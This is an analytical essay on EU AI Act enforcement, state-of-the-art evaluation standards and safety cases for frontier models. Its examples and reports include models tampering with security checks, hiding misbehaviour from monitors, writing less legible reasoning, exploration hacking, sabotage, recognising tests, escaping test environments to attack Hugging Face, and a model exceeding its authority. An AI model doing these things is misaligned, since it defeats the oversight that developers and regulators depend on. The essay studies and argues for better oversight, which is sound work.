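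Article 55 of the Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risk that arises from the most advanced capabilities and could cause large-scale harm. Developers must evaluate these models with protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, assess and reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. The article does not specify a particular test or training method.

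The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, July 2025) adds detail through ten commitments on safety and security. Developers who sign must always consider four risks: loss of control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents. Most of the relevant developers have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*.

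A developer can show that it complies with the Act without signing the Code, and one that signs can still face a challenge. Under the Code's objectives, adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". Martino Lena describes the Code as creating a presumption of compliance, but Article 55 reserves that presumption for formal European standards. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, could therefore agree that a developer followed the Code and still find that it broke the Act. This is most likely to happen when the developer and the Office interpret a vague word such as "appropriate" differently.

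### Three degrees of deference in one code

The Code gives developers different amounts of freedom over evaluations, safety measures and security. Measure 3.2 requires evaluations to be "at least state-of-the-art", which the glossary defines as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". The measure doesn't prescribe a method, and its examples include both fixed question sets and human attack teams, so the company with 300 recorded prompts could use either. But its evaluations must also include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, which a fixed list can't provide. A company that ran only the 300 prompts would probably fall short in Europe, even though the same test could satisfy California's law. It could still use the prompts for the quick checks that the Code requires during development, which don't have to meet the full standard.

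Evaluations must also be reproducible, free of flaws that would distort the result, and a reasonable guide to behaviour outside the test. A developer can support this last requirement by documenting how its test environment differs from real use. OpenAI's check of whether a judge model could distinguish simulated coding records from real ones is one example.

The standard for safety measures is looser. Measure 5.1 requires them to be "appropriate", which includes being robust enough against people who try to defeat them. The measure covers training a model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its training data and monitoring its answers, so it applies to many of the alignment methods that experts dispute. Under the glossary, an appropriate measure can be a best practice, defined as whatever developers of these models accept among themselves as most effective. That definition alone would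 let the industry set its own standard for alignment training, but Recital (a), one of the Code's introductory principles, limits that freedom. Under the recital, an appropriate measure "will often" have to match or exceed the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. Because the requirement applies only "often", the AI Office has to argue each case.

There is a reasonable case for being stricter about tests than about training, because good tests would let officials judge the training by its results and leave the choice of technique to the developer. But officials often can't tell from current tests whether training has removed a bad behaviour or hidden it. In those cases, a strict rule on evaluations doesn't make up for a loose one on training.

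The Code treats security differently. It lists specific protections, and under Measure 6.2 a developer that departs from certain of them must use alternatives that achieve the same objectives and justify those alternatives to the AI Office. This is the EU's version of the justified alternative, and it is easier to apply here because the objective is fairly concrete. One of the threats a developer must plan for is a group comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an attack. An official and a developer can usefully argue about whether a protection would stop that group, but nobody has described an equally clear opponent for training meant to keep a model honest.

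Two other recitals affect how much freedom a developer has. Recital (f) accepts that finding the most effective safety methods "remains an evolving challenge", and says that a more efficient method should count as an advance in the state of the art if the developer can demonstrate that it is at least as safe. Recital (g) endorses the precautionary principle, particularly where scientific data do "not yet permit a complete assessment" of a risk. If a developer cites (f) to defend a more efficient test, a regulator who doubts the test will cite (g). The regulator should usually win if the data are poor, because a developer can hardly demonstrate equal safety without good data. But recital (g)'s only concrete instruction is to consider current trends when identifying risks, so it gives the regulator less support than the term "precautionary principle" suggests.

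### What the developer has to justify

A developer that signs the Code must send the AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the market. Under Measure 7.2, the report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, explain how the developer decided to go ahead, and give the foreseeable conditions under which the justification "would no longer hold".

The last requirement is especially useful when experts disagree about a method. Suppose a developer relies on a monitor that catches 90% of the misbehaviour planted in test records. The developer could state in its report that the justification fails if the catch rate drops below 80%. If that happens after release, the developer has to update the report and can't easily claim that the drop doesn't matter. The AI Office should press developers for conditions that someone can check, because a vague one such as "if monitoring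 becomes inadequate" would be much less useful.

A developer must also update the report if the model changes materially, if a serious incident occurs, or if evaluation methods improve materially. It therefore can't keep relying on a test just because the test was respectable at launch. For its most capable models, it normally has to send an updated report every six months even if none of these has happened.

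Measure 7.3 requires the developer to give the results of all relevant evaluations and explain how it scored them and how it drew out the model's abilities. The report must disclose choices such as OpenAI's decision to count refusals as successes. The developer must also describe the limits of its safety measures. The Code's example is that training on instances of bad behaviour can make later ones harder to identify. Another measure gives a less legible chain of thought as an example of a change worth reporting.

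The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples help an official understand a test, but they are a weak check on it. If the scoring is wrong in 5% of cases, the chance that at least one of the five shows the problem is

$$1-0.95^5\approx 23\%.$$

The official would need 59 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing an error. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and should do so whenever a release depends heavily on one test.

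The rule on justifying the choice of method is weaker. Under Measure 10.1, a developer must keep track of its reasons for relying on a particular best practice, state-of-the-art method or newer method, but must share them only if the AI Office asks. The Office could therefore know that a company used 300 prompts without knowing why it rejected a human team.

The AI Office receives the Model Report without redactions, apart from any that national security law requires, while the public gets at most a summary. In California, by contrast, outsiders can read a developer's framework, but no official has to judge whether it is adequate. The European arrangement makes expert review easier, but outsiders can't readily tell how demanding the review was. The arrangement also doesn't amount to approval before release, and a developer acting in good faith may send the full report up to 15 business days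 late if it provides an interim version with the main justification.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Under Measure 4.1, the developer decides how much risk is acceptable. It defines measurable tiers of risk, based at least partly on what a model can do, and explains how it uses them to reach a decision. It may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable by its own criteria. There is no public limit comparable to the one American regulators set for catastrophic aircraft failures.

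The developer must include a safety margin that reflects the weaknesses of its tests. Suppose that the model that scored 57% when the tester left out refusals would enter its developer's next tier at 60%. If users of the developer's earlier models typically got results five percentage points higher than its tests did, a five-point margin would raise the score to 62% and put the model in the higher tier. But the developer also chooses the margin. An official who thinks ten points would be safer can challenge the justification for five but has no official figure to cite.

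A demanding standard for methods can't fill this gap. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023), a legal analysis of an earlier draft of the Act, questioned whether the state of the art gives any principled reason for stopping at one level of precaution. An AI company can always add another safety measure, and it can't determine how many are enough just by knowing which are the most advanced.

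### Rival claims to the state of the art

Two developers could test similar models for biological capability in different ways. One might count refusals as successes, while the other tests a helpful-only version of its model. Each could tell the AI Office that its approach is the state of the art. The Code's definition doesn't give the Office a way to choose between them, because both approaches are plausibly at the forefront of research.

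Earlier EU usage does little to clarify "state of the art". *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* found the phrase vague "to the point of being circular", since it was unclear whether technical standards should follow the state of the art or define it. A draft Commission request for AI standards stated that the state of the art doesn't necessarily include research that is still experimental. In medical device regulation, the phrase seems to mean something closer to current good practice in industry. The Code's definition goes further than good practice but doesn't settle whether an experimental method can qualify. This matters for frontier models because many of the most promising methods, such as reading a model's internal activity, are still experimental.

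The Commission decides whether a developer has broken the Act, and the EU's Court of Justice can review any fine, but neither has a published procedure for choosing between the two developers' claims. Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026), in *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management*, identify this gap and propose a way to fill it. Their memo comes from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and the think tank The Future Society. Co-author Marta Ziosi was a vice-chair of a working group for the Code, so the memo draws on inside knowledge but isn't a detached assessment.

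Eder and colleagues start from the glossary, where best practice is what developers accept among themselves and the state of the art goes beyond it. They infer that the wider community of experts, including academics and civil society, must validate a method before it counts as state of the art. The text could also be read to include one developer's private method that is better than anything its competitors use, since this too would go beyond accepted practice. The memo's interpretation is more workable, because under the other reading any developer could declare itself at the forefront and officials would be unable to disagree.

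### Three criteria for a state-of-the-art method

The Future Society's *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026), a summary of the memo, explains the three criteria a method would have to meet.

The first criterion is availability, which means developers must be able to adopt the method now. Its inventor may keep some details secret if publishing them would create a security risk or make the method less effective.

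Proportionality means that the method offers the best available trade-off between effectiveness and burden. Suppose three tests have the following costs and success rates.

| Test | Cost | Serious weaknesses found |
|---|---|---|
| 300 recorded prompts | €20,000 | 40% |
| Human team, two weeks | €200,000 | 75% |
| Older human protocol, three weeks | €300,000 | 70% |

The older protocol fails the criterion because the two-week team costs less and finds more. Both of the other tests pass, since neither is better on both counts. To choose between them, someone has to decide whether finding another 35% of weaknesses is worth €180,000. If the chance that a serious weakness leads to a disaster is one in 1,000, the human team is worth the extra money when the disaster would cost more than

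$$\frac{€180{,}000}{0.35\times 0.001}\approx €514\text{ million}.$$

An expert who puts the chance at one in 100,000 would require a disaster of about €51 billion to justify the human team. Eder and colleagues would let the precautionary principle justify more demanding methods when risks are high or uncertain. For a possible pandemic, both experts would probably choose the human team. For ordinary fraud they might not both do so, and the AI Office can't use the criterion to decide which of them to believe. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) notes that the Code already ties more extensive testing to the results of lighter checks, which would at least reserve the expensive tests for models that need them.

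The memo's remaining criterion, verifiability, requires developers to document their methods and make any test results reproducible, so that others can examine them.

### Applying the criteria to helpful-only testing

Testing a helpful-only version is clearly available, at least to a company that trains its own model, since OpenAI used one in its evaluation of GPT-6 Astra. It is probably proportionate when testing for biological weapons capabilities. Building the extra version should cost little compared with training the model, and it lets the developer measure performance on the refused questions instead of guessing. It also adds a security burden, because the helpful-only version would be more useful to a thief than the ordinary one. For a less dangerous capability, counting refusals as successes may be good enough, since it requires almost no extra work and errs toward overstating the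 model's capability.

Verifiability is harder, because an outside scientist can't reproduce the result without access to the helpful-only version. The Code partly addresses this by requiring developers, in most cases, to give independent evaluators access after release to the version of a model with the fewest safety measures. But this includes a helpful-only version only "if it exists", so a developer that never builds one has none to share. The AI Office could close that gap by recognising helpful-only testing as the state of the art for dangerous capabilities. It should also require evidence that the helpful-only version is about as capable as the ordinary one, because a weaker substitute would make the model look safer than it is.

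On these criteria, the developer with the helpful-only version has the better claim. The criteria work well here because most of the dispute is factual. They would help much less in deciding how much monitorability a developer may give up for a better-behaved model.

Reproducible results may also fail to show that a model is safe. *Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of behavioural testing, distinguishes claims that outsiders can routinely check by running a model from claims that a serious danger is absent. Anyone with access could confirm that none of the 300 prompts works, but this would not show that no attack works. The paper applies its distinction to 21 governance schemes but checks only four against the legal text, so its verdicts on individual schemes deserve some caution, though the distinction itself is sound. The AI Office should therefore recognise a method only for a stated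 purpose. The 300 prompts might be state of the art for checking known attacks but fall far short of it for showing that a model is safe to release.

### How the AI Office would choose

Eder and colleagues propose a three-step process. The first step is monitoring, in which officials look for gaps in current methods. They might notice, for example, that models increasingly recognise tests, which makes good results harder to trust. A university or company could then develop a way to detect when a model suspects it is being tested but does not say so, and send its evidence to the AI Office through a secure channel. Finally, the Office would assess the method against the three criteria and announce whether it is now the state of the art. If the claim is contested, the Office can ask for an opinion from the Scientific Panel, a body of independent experts that supports enforcement of the Act.

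The Office would record its decisions in a register of state-of-the-art measures and restrict access to sensitive details. The register would show developers what officials expect and outside researchers which measures they need to improve on. A listing wouldn't have the force of law, but developers who sign the Code would find it hard to ignore if the Office published the register as guidance, because they agree to interpret the Code's safety chapter in accordance with the AI Office's guidance on the Act.

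The Commission has begun to publish detailed interpretations of the Code. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), released in October, analyses who inside a company should manage systemic risk and includes a checklist. There appears to be no comparable official guide to the state of the art. The October report could draw on good practice in other safety-critical industries, but those industries offer much less guidance on how to tell whether a model is hiding its intentions.

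### A public list of judgement calls

Martino Lena argues that the Code lets developers decide which of their choices are worth disclosing and how much justification is enough. She proposes making the AI Office responsible for a taxonomy of the points in a model's life at which someone has to make a judgement that isn't purely technical. The taxonomy could follow the Code's existing stages, from identifying risks to monitoring a model after release. Developers would report their choice at each point and the principles behind it, but the Office wouldn't prescribe an answer.

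The entry for refused test questions might list the three scoring rules and helpful-only testing. A developer would mark its choice, explain it, and give the score under each alternative it could calculate. The Code already requires developers to describe their scoring, so the main gain would be easier comparison. An official could see within minutes that four developers use one rule and a fifth uses another, instead of searching five long reports for a sentence about scoring.

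The taxonomy would also cover decisions that no test can settle. One of Martino Lena's examples is Anthropic's decision not to give the UK AI Security Institute access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators. She thinks either decision could have been made in good faith, but the public shouldn't have to depend on good faith.

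She considers it too optimistic to ask regulators for fixed safety standards while the technology changes so quickly. Leaving them out makes her proposal easier to adopt but limits what it can achieve. Officials who can see that a developer has accepted a large loss of monitorability still need some standard for deciding whether to object. The taxonomy would be most useful for disputes about values, and the register for disputes about facts, so the AI Office could sensibly use both.

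### Whether a register would freeze methods

A register could unintentionally discourage better methods. A developer that uses an unlisted test has to persuade officials that it is at least as good as a listed one, and many developers will choose a listed test just to avoid this. If a better test appears every six months and the AI Office takes a year to assess each one, the register will always be two tests behind. Listing a test can also make it less informative, because developers may train their models, deliberately or not, on similar questions.

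Companies may also compete over the register. A large developer could submit a method that it already uses and that smaller rivals would find expensive. The verifiability criterion gives some protection, since outsiders could check whether the method works, but a method that works well can still be more burdensome than necessary.

The Code makes a freeze less likely. Evaluations must be "at least" state of the art, which leaves room for something better, and recital (f) favours more efficient alternatives. The AI Office could reduce this risk further by giving each entry an expiry date and letting developers justify alternatives, as they already can for security. It could also list methods that no longer suffice, such as using a fixed set of prompts as the only test of a model's refusals. This would rule out weak methods without requiring developers to adopt a particular strong one or officials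 to know which is best.

Martino Lena's taxonomy is less likely to lock developers into current methods because it lists questions instead of approved answers. But it could still push developers towards the same answers, because she wants officials to identify those whose choices are consistently unusual, and a company that expects extra scrutiny may prefer to do what everyone else does. The unusual company may have the better test, so officials should treat an unusual choice as a reason to ask questions, without assuming that the majority is right. The list of questions will also become outdated, so it needs a place for developers to report judgement calls that nobody anticipated.

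A slow and rigid register could well be worse than none. But one with expiry dates and a route for alternatives would probably be better than the current arrangement, in which each developer can describe its own method as the state of the art and wait to see whether the AI Office disagrees.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The European Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. Developers had already been subject to the duties for a year, during which the AI Office held private discussions with them about compliance. The Commission still prefers to try such discussions first and may use its formal powers when they aren't sufficient. Private discussion lets officials raise doubts about a test without starting a legal dispute, but it prevents outsiders from seeing which methods the Office has accepted.

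The first formal requests for information followed within weeks. Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies had received them, according to a Commission spokesman. This fits the date of 24 August given in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers. Mondaq, a site that publishes legal commentary, dates the first requests to 29 August, which is too late because Borak's report had already appeared. The confusion may come from a post about enforcement that weekend by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, which The Star reported in *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

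Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that Virkkunen later named OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies as recipients. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she said the Commission had asked the largest companies how they used outside experts to test their models and how they monitored the models after release. On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped from test environments, including how many incidents had occurred and which were in Europe.

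The Code requires developers to submit an initial report within five days of learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. Virkkunen said that companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission still lacked an overall view and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. Without a full count of failures, the Commission will struggle to judge which methods prevent them.

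If a developer's answers are unsatisfactory, the Commission can require documents and other information under Article 91. The AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92 if that information is insufficient or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including source code. Article 93 lets the Commission request safety measures and restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

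Article 93 makes it fairly hard for the Commission to impose its own method. Its general power to request compliance measures covers Articles 53 and 54, which deal with matters such as documentation and copyright, but not Article 55. To request measures that reduce a systemic risk, the Commission must first conduct an evaluation that raises a "serious and substantiated concern". It therefore needs evidence about the model, and can't order a developer to replace one disputed safeguard with another just because its scientists prefer the alternative. Developers can also offer commitments during talks with the AI Office, and the Commission can make them binding. This may be the most practical way to resolve a dispute over methods, since the developer can propose a measure it knows how to carry out.

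The fines are much larger than those in American state laws. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. But the Commission can fine a developer only if it broke the rules intentionally or negligently. A company that picked a method with respectable scientific support would have a good argument that it did neither, unless the AI Office had already warned it that the method was inadequate. A register would weaken that argument by giving developers notice of what the Office expects. If the Office accepted a method, that wouldn't by itself settle a claim for compensation under the EU's Product Liability Directive.

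The Commission is also building the expertise to disagree with developers. The Scientific Panel has 60 members, and Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, is the lead scientific adviser, according to Verdict. The panel can ask the Commission to request information and can formally alert the AI Office to a systemic risk. The Commission is preparing secure environments where it can test the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing the technology news site Heise.

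Staffing may be the tighter limit. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, found the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Until the Office has more of its own testers, it will have to judge most disputed methods from what developers write about them.

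## The written case for a chosen method and how a regulator reviews it

A safety case is the most demanding document a developer can write to defend a disputed method. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), British nuclear regulation formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and their use has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings.

A safety case consists of claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement about the system, such as "this model is safe enough for our engineers to use". Evidence is the developer's data, calculations or proofs. An argument explains why the evidence is enough to support the claim. Big claims usually rest on smaller ones, and each of those needs its own argument and evidence.

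*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to decisions about developing a model as well as releasing it. Anthropic published some sketches of safety cases in 2024 and thought a full one could easily run to hundreds of pages. It thought a mathematical guarantee of safety was probably infeasible, but wanted a clear argument that others could check, ideally ending in a bound on the probability of catastrophe.

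### A short safety case for a disputed method

Suppose a developer wants its engineers to use a new model on the company's own software for three months, or about 20,000 tasks. In 50 of 1,000 test tasks, an earlier version of the model switched off security checks that got in its way. The developer penalised this behaviour in training and then saw none of it in 3,000 new test tasks. It also uses a second model to monitor the new model's reasoning for signs of tampering. Its top claim is that no more than five cases of tampering will go undetected over the three months.

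| Claim | Evidence | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| The model will tamper in at most 0.1% of tasks | No tampering in 3,000 tests | The model behaves at work as it does in tests |
| The monitor will catch 90% of the tampering | It caught 180 of 200 planted cases | Real tampering resembles the planted cases |

On these figures, the model tampers in at most 20 tasks and the monitor misses 2 of them, which is within the limit.

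The expert dispute enters at the argument in the first row. Both sides can accept that the model passed 3,000 tests. They disagree about whether the penalties removed the tendency to tamper or only hid it. If the pessimists are right, the model might still tamper in 5% of real tasks. That would be 1,000 cases, of which the monitor would miss 100. If $h$ is the probability that the pessimists are right, the expected number of undetected cases is

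$$2(1-h)+100h=2+98h.$$

This stays within the limit of five only if $h$ is below about 3%, so the developer needs to be about 97% sure of one side of a question that divides experts. Another 3,000 clean tests of the same kind would reduce the 2 to about 1 but leave the 100 unchanged.

The developer could instead make the case depend less on $h$, for example by having an engineer approve every change to a security check. If engineers wrongly approve 4 of 100 planted changes in a trial, and their errors are independent of the monitor's, the pessimists' figure falls to $1{,}000\times 0.1\times 0.04=4$. The model is then within the limit whichever side is right.

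### What the developer has to put in writing

A regulator has no good reason to defer until the document contains at least the following:

- The alternatives the developer considered, and why it rejected them. The company in the example could have retrained the model without the tasks that had rewarded tampering. If it decided against this because retraining would take six weeks, it should say so. Delay is a legitimate reason, but the regulator can't weigh it against the risk if the developer doesn't mention it.
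- The best evidence against the chosen method, described in a way its critics would accept as fair. Safety engineers use the word "defeater" for a possible fact that would undermine the evidence, and the developer should explain what it did about each one.
- The limits of the tests, such as how test tasks differ from real work and how often the model wrote that it might be in a test.
- Who inside the company disagreed, what they objected to, and how the decision-makers answered.
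- The findings that would void the case. The EU's Model Report already requires something similar. In the example, the developer can calculate one: with engineers approving changes, the pessimists' figure goes above five if the monitor's catch rate falls below 87.5%.

A company is probably most tempted to leave internal disagreement out of its written case. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) reports that two OpenAI employees emailed executives months before the company's models broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face. The employees worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time. According to the employees, the company added no security protocols.

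Somebody in a large company will object to almost anything, so an objection alone doesn't prove that a method is bad. A regulator usually learns more from the reply. It can test a reply like "we checked, and the monitor covers this", but "we have a launch date" shows that nobody answered the objection.

### Reviewing reasons without settling the science

Kenneth Bamberger, a law professor at Berkeley, developed a legal theory that supports this kind of review in *Regulation as Delegation* (2006). He argued that when a regulator sets a broad goal and lets companies decide how to reach it, it delegates discretion to them much as Congress delegates discretion to agencies. Finding and punishing violations works for clear rules but is a poor way to oversee judgement. Bamberger worried about honest mistakes as well as cheating, because a company's routines and incentives can filter out bad news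 before it reaches the people who decide. He therefore wanted companies with this discretion to face the kind of accountability the law requires of agencies.

For American agencies, part of that accountability is "hard look" review, in which judges examine an agency's reasoning without choosing the policy themselves. The leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The federal car safety agency had required new cars to have either airbags or automatic seat belts. It dropped the requirement after learning that carmakers planned to use automatic belts in nearly all their cars, most of which drivers could easily detach. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the agency had acted arbitrarily because it never considered requiring airbags without the seat belt option, though it had earlier found airbags effective.

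Under *State Farm*, a court asks whether the agency relied on factors that Congress didn't intend it to consider, ignored an important part of the problem, or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence. It also asks whether the decision is too implausible to be explained by expertise or a difference of opinion. The agency must defend its decision with the reasons it gave at the time, not ones its lawyers thought of later. A regulator should hold developers to the same rule, which is easy to enforce if developers must date and file their reasons before they act.

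In another decision that month, *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, the Court upheld the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's choice to assume, without proof, that buried nuclear waste would never leak. The commission had used this assumption to estimate the environmental effects of reactors. The Court accepted it because the commission had disclosed the uncertainty, used the assumption for a limited purpose, and offset it with cautious assumptions elsewhere. The Court wrote that judges should be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science".

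In the example, the developer's choice to penalise tampering would pass these questions if its reasons were something like the following. It tested retraining on a smaller model, where tampering fell only from 5% to 2%. It admits that it can't rule out hidden tampering, so it has added the engineers' approval. The regulator's scientists might still prefer retraining, but the developer has dealt with the main alternative and the main objection, and has offset its doubtful assumption much as the nuclear commission did.

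The choice of monitor fails review if the regulator finds that the 200 planted cases came from the previous model's records. A company researcher later planted 20 cases in the new model's records, and the monitor caught only 12, because the new model writes down less of its reasoning. The developer left this result out of its written case and didn't discuss a monitor that reads the model's actions as well as its reasoning, although it already uses one to watch customers' use of its models. Twenty cases are too few to establish a catch rate of 60%, but if that is the true rate, the pessimists' figure rises from 4 to 16. A regulator can see that omitting the test result matters without knowing which monitor is best.

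A court that finds an agency's reasons inadequate usually sends the decision back to the agency. The regulator can likewise send the written case back to the developer. If the developer then plants 200 test cases in the new model's records and the better monitor catches 180 of them, the developer can resubmit its written case and go ahead with its original plan.

An agency's reasons are public, and its opponents look for flaws in them. State Farm, an insurer that would save money if cars were safer, had a financial reason to do so. A developer's safety case, however, may reach only the regulator, so someone else has to look for the flaws. Review can also change behaviour for the worse. Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst, who studied the car safety agency, argued that court challenges pushed it away from writing rules and towards recalls, which were easier to defend. A regulator can reduce this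 problem by saving its hardest questions for the steps on which a severe harm depends.

 

The Court's deference to predictions at the frontiers of science shouldn't extend to developers, because they have no public mandate to make those predictions. When the science is evenly balanced, the regulator should let the developer choose a method only if the public would be safe enough even if that choice turned out to be wrong.

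### A safety case that rests mostly on theory

Some safety cases can't yet meet this standard. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) presents one such case, written partly to find its gaps. The paper considers a hypothetical, slightly superhuman model that does AI research inside a company. The model works for perhaps 12 hours at a time in a datacentre with no outside connection, then sends back something like a research paper. The main danger the paper examines is sabotage, such as false results that humans can't recognise as false.

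The developer therefore trains the model through debate. Two AI systems argue over an answer, a human or simulated human judge decides disputed points, and the outcome determines the systems' rewards. In Buhl and colleagues' version, one system breaks its answer into smaller claims and the other assigns a probability to each. The developer hopes that honesty is the winning strategy, so that a model that learns to debate well also learns to be honest.

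The case has four main claims:

1. Training has brought both debaters close to their best possible strategies.
2. Debaters that play this way give wrong answers only rarely.
3. Further training during use keeps the error rate low.
4. So few errors can't cause unacceptable harm.

The last claim rests partly on arithmetic. Suppose the model takes 10,000 actions in a run and each has an independent 0.1% chance of being bad, for an average of 10 bad actions. Sabotage is extremely unlikely if it takes 50 bad actions, but if it takes only 8, the model reaches that number in about 78% of runs. Buhl and colleagues warn that a model may need fewer bad actions as it becomes more capable.

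The claim about training has much weaker support. A model might avoid trying certain winning strategies so that training doesn't reinforce them, which researchers call exploration hacking. The developer needs evidence that this didn't happen, and nobody knows how to get it reliably. Buhl and colleagues assume that exploration hacking is the main way training could go wrong, but they call this mostly a hunch and leave the space for evidence blank. They also leave a blank for evidence that small changes in the debaters' probabilities won't change the answer. That gap may matter less for safety, because their preferred form of debate gives no answer when this condition fails.

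They conclude that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". A developer that relied on it today should fail review, even with a correct proof that honest debaters win, because the proof wouldn't show that training had produced honest debaters. The claims also depend on one another. If a reviewer gave each of the four a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the whole argument would have only a 66% chance of holding.

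Buhl and colleagues suggest combining debate with other arguments, such as tests of the model's behaviour or studies of its internal workings. Adding a second argument of equal strength would cut the chance that the whole case fails from 34% to about 12%, but only if the two arguments were independent. In the meantime, a regulator can use the blanks in the case to see exactly which research the developer would have to finish before asking for deference.

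### Cases written to confirm a conclusion

Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers use the term "safety case" but have adopted too little of the practice behind it. Aerospace engineers build a safety case from the start of design until the system is retired. An aircraft is safe because of the decisions they made throughout that process, not merely because it didn't crash in tests. AI researchers mostly start with a finished model and argue that nobody found anything wrong with it.

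They also criticise a published template in which evidence supports a claim about cyberattacks with no argument connecting the two. Following that template in the example above would remove the right-hand column of the table, which would no longer show the expert dispute.

Their point about timing is good. If the developer had started its case before training, it would have had to explain why it was using tasks that rewarded tampering. But starting earlier doesn't solve hidden misbehaviour. The example case from Feakins and colleagues draws on the AI field's existing research and safety methods, and they accept that many quantitative techniques from safety engineering may not work well for frontier AI. A regulator can learn more from a longer record about how careful the developer was, but whether test results will hold in real use remains uncertain.

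They also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what everyone already believes. The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In September 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005.

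Charles Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that careful work on the Nimrod's safety case could have caught the design flaws behind the fire. But the people involved assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and they treated the case as paperwork. BAE left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, failed to read BAE's reports. A developer with a launch date and a model that has passed all its tests could easily assume that the model is safe too.

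One remedy is to assign a critic. Clymer and colleagues proposed in 2024 that reviewers read a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, and that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them. That is a weak argument against using both. The Nimrod case suggests that the critic should have to write a document, because an adviser who only has to approve someone else's document can do so without reading it.

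Another remedy is to have someone other than the model's builders write the safety case, so that the builders aren't defending their own work. Haddon-Cave, however, wanted people who knew the aircraft to write safety cases in-house, because outsourcing had separated the paperwork from that knowledge. A sensible compromise is for the builders to write the case and for people with full access but no stake in the launch to write a critique. The regulator should receive both documents before anyone at the company has reconciled them.

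### OpenAI's adoption of safety cases

OpenAI began to adopt safety cases after the Hugging Face attack. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), it wrote that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

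The guidelines include some of the protections described above. They call for dissent through "pre-mortems", in which people explain in advance how a project could fail. Several senior managers review each case, and any of them can veto the training run, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* from the Chinese technology site IT之家. The managers in charge of the run also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. But the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a model inside or outside the company, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

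By November OpenAI had gone further. According to Raj's *Stopped in 35 secs* (2026), it now requires an approved safety case for every research job in which a model works as an agent. The company's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, adds that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and again before release. This partly answers the complaint that AI safety cases start too late.

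In September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests found that the model was less honest about its actions than its predecessor and more likely to exceed its authority. This is evidence that the company acts on bad test results, but not that safety cases work, because OpenAI was only then publishing its first guidelines.

The September guidelines give vetoes only to OpenAI employees, namely the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would add the board and members of the technical staff, so that the vetoes aren't all held at one level of management. He also doubts that following the whole list would amount to a real safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. The November post does give a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board a role in overseeing decisions, but it says only that an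 internal advisory group "may" review them.

The dissent requirement soon ran into a difficulty when it emerged on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety-case programme. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. According to Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*, OpenAI accuses the three of passing on sensitive information without following proper procedures and denies that it fires people for raising concerns.

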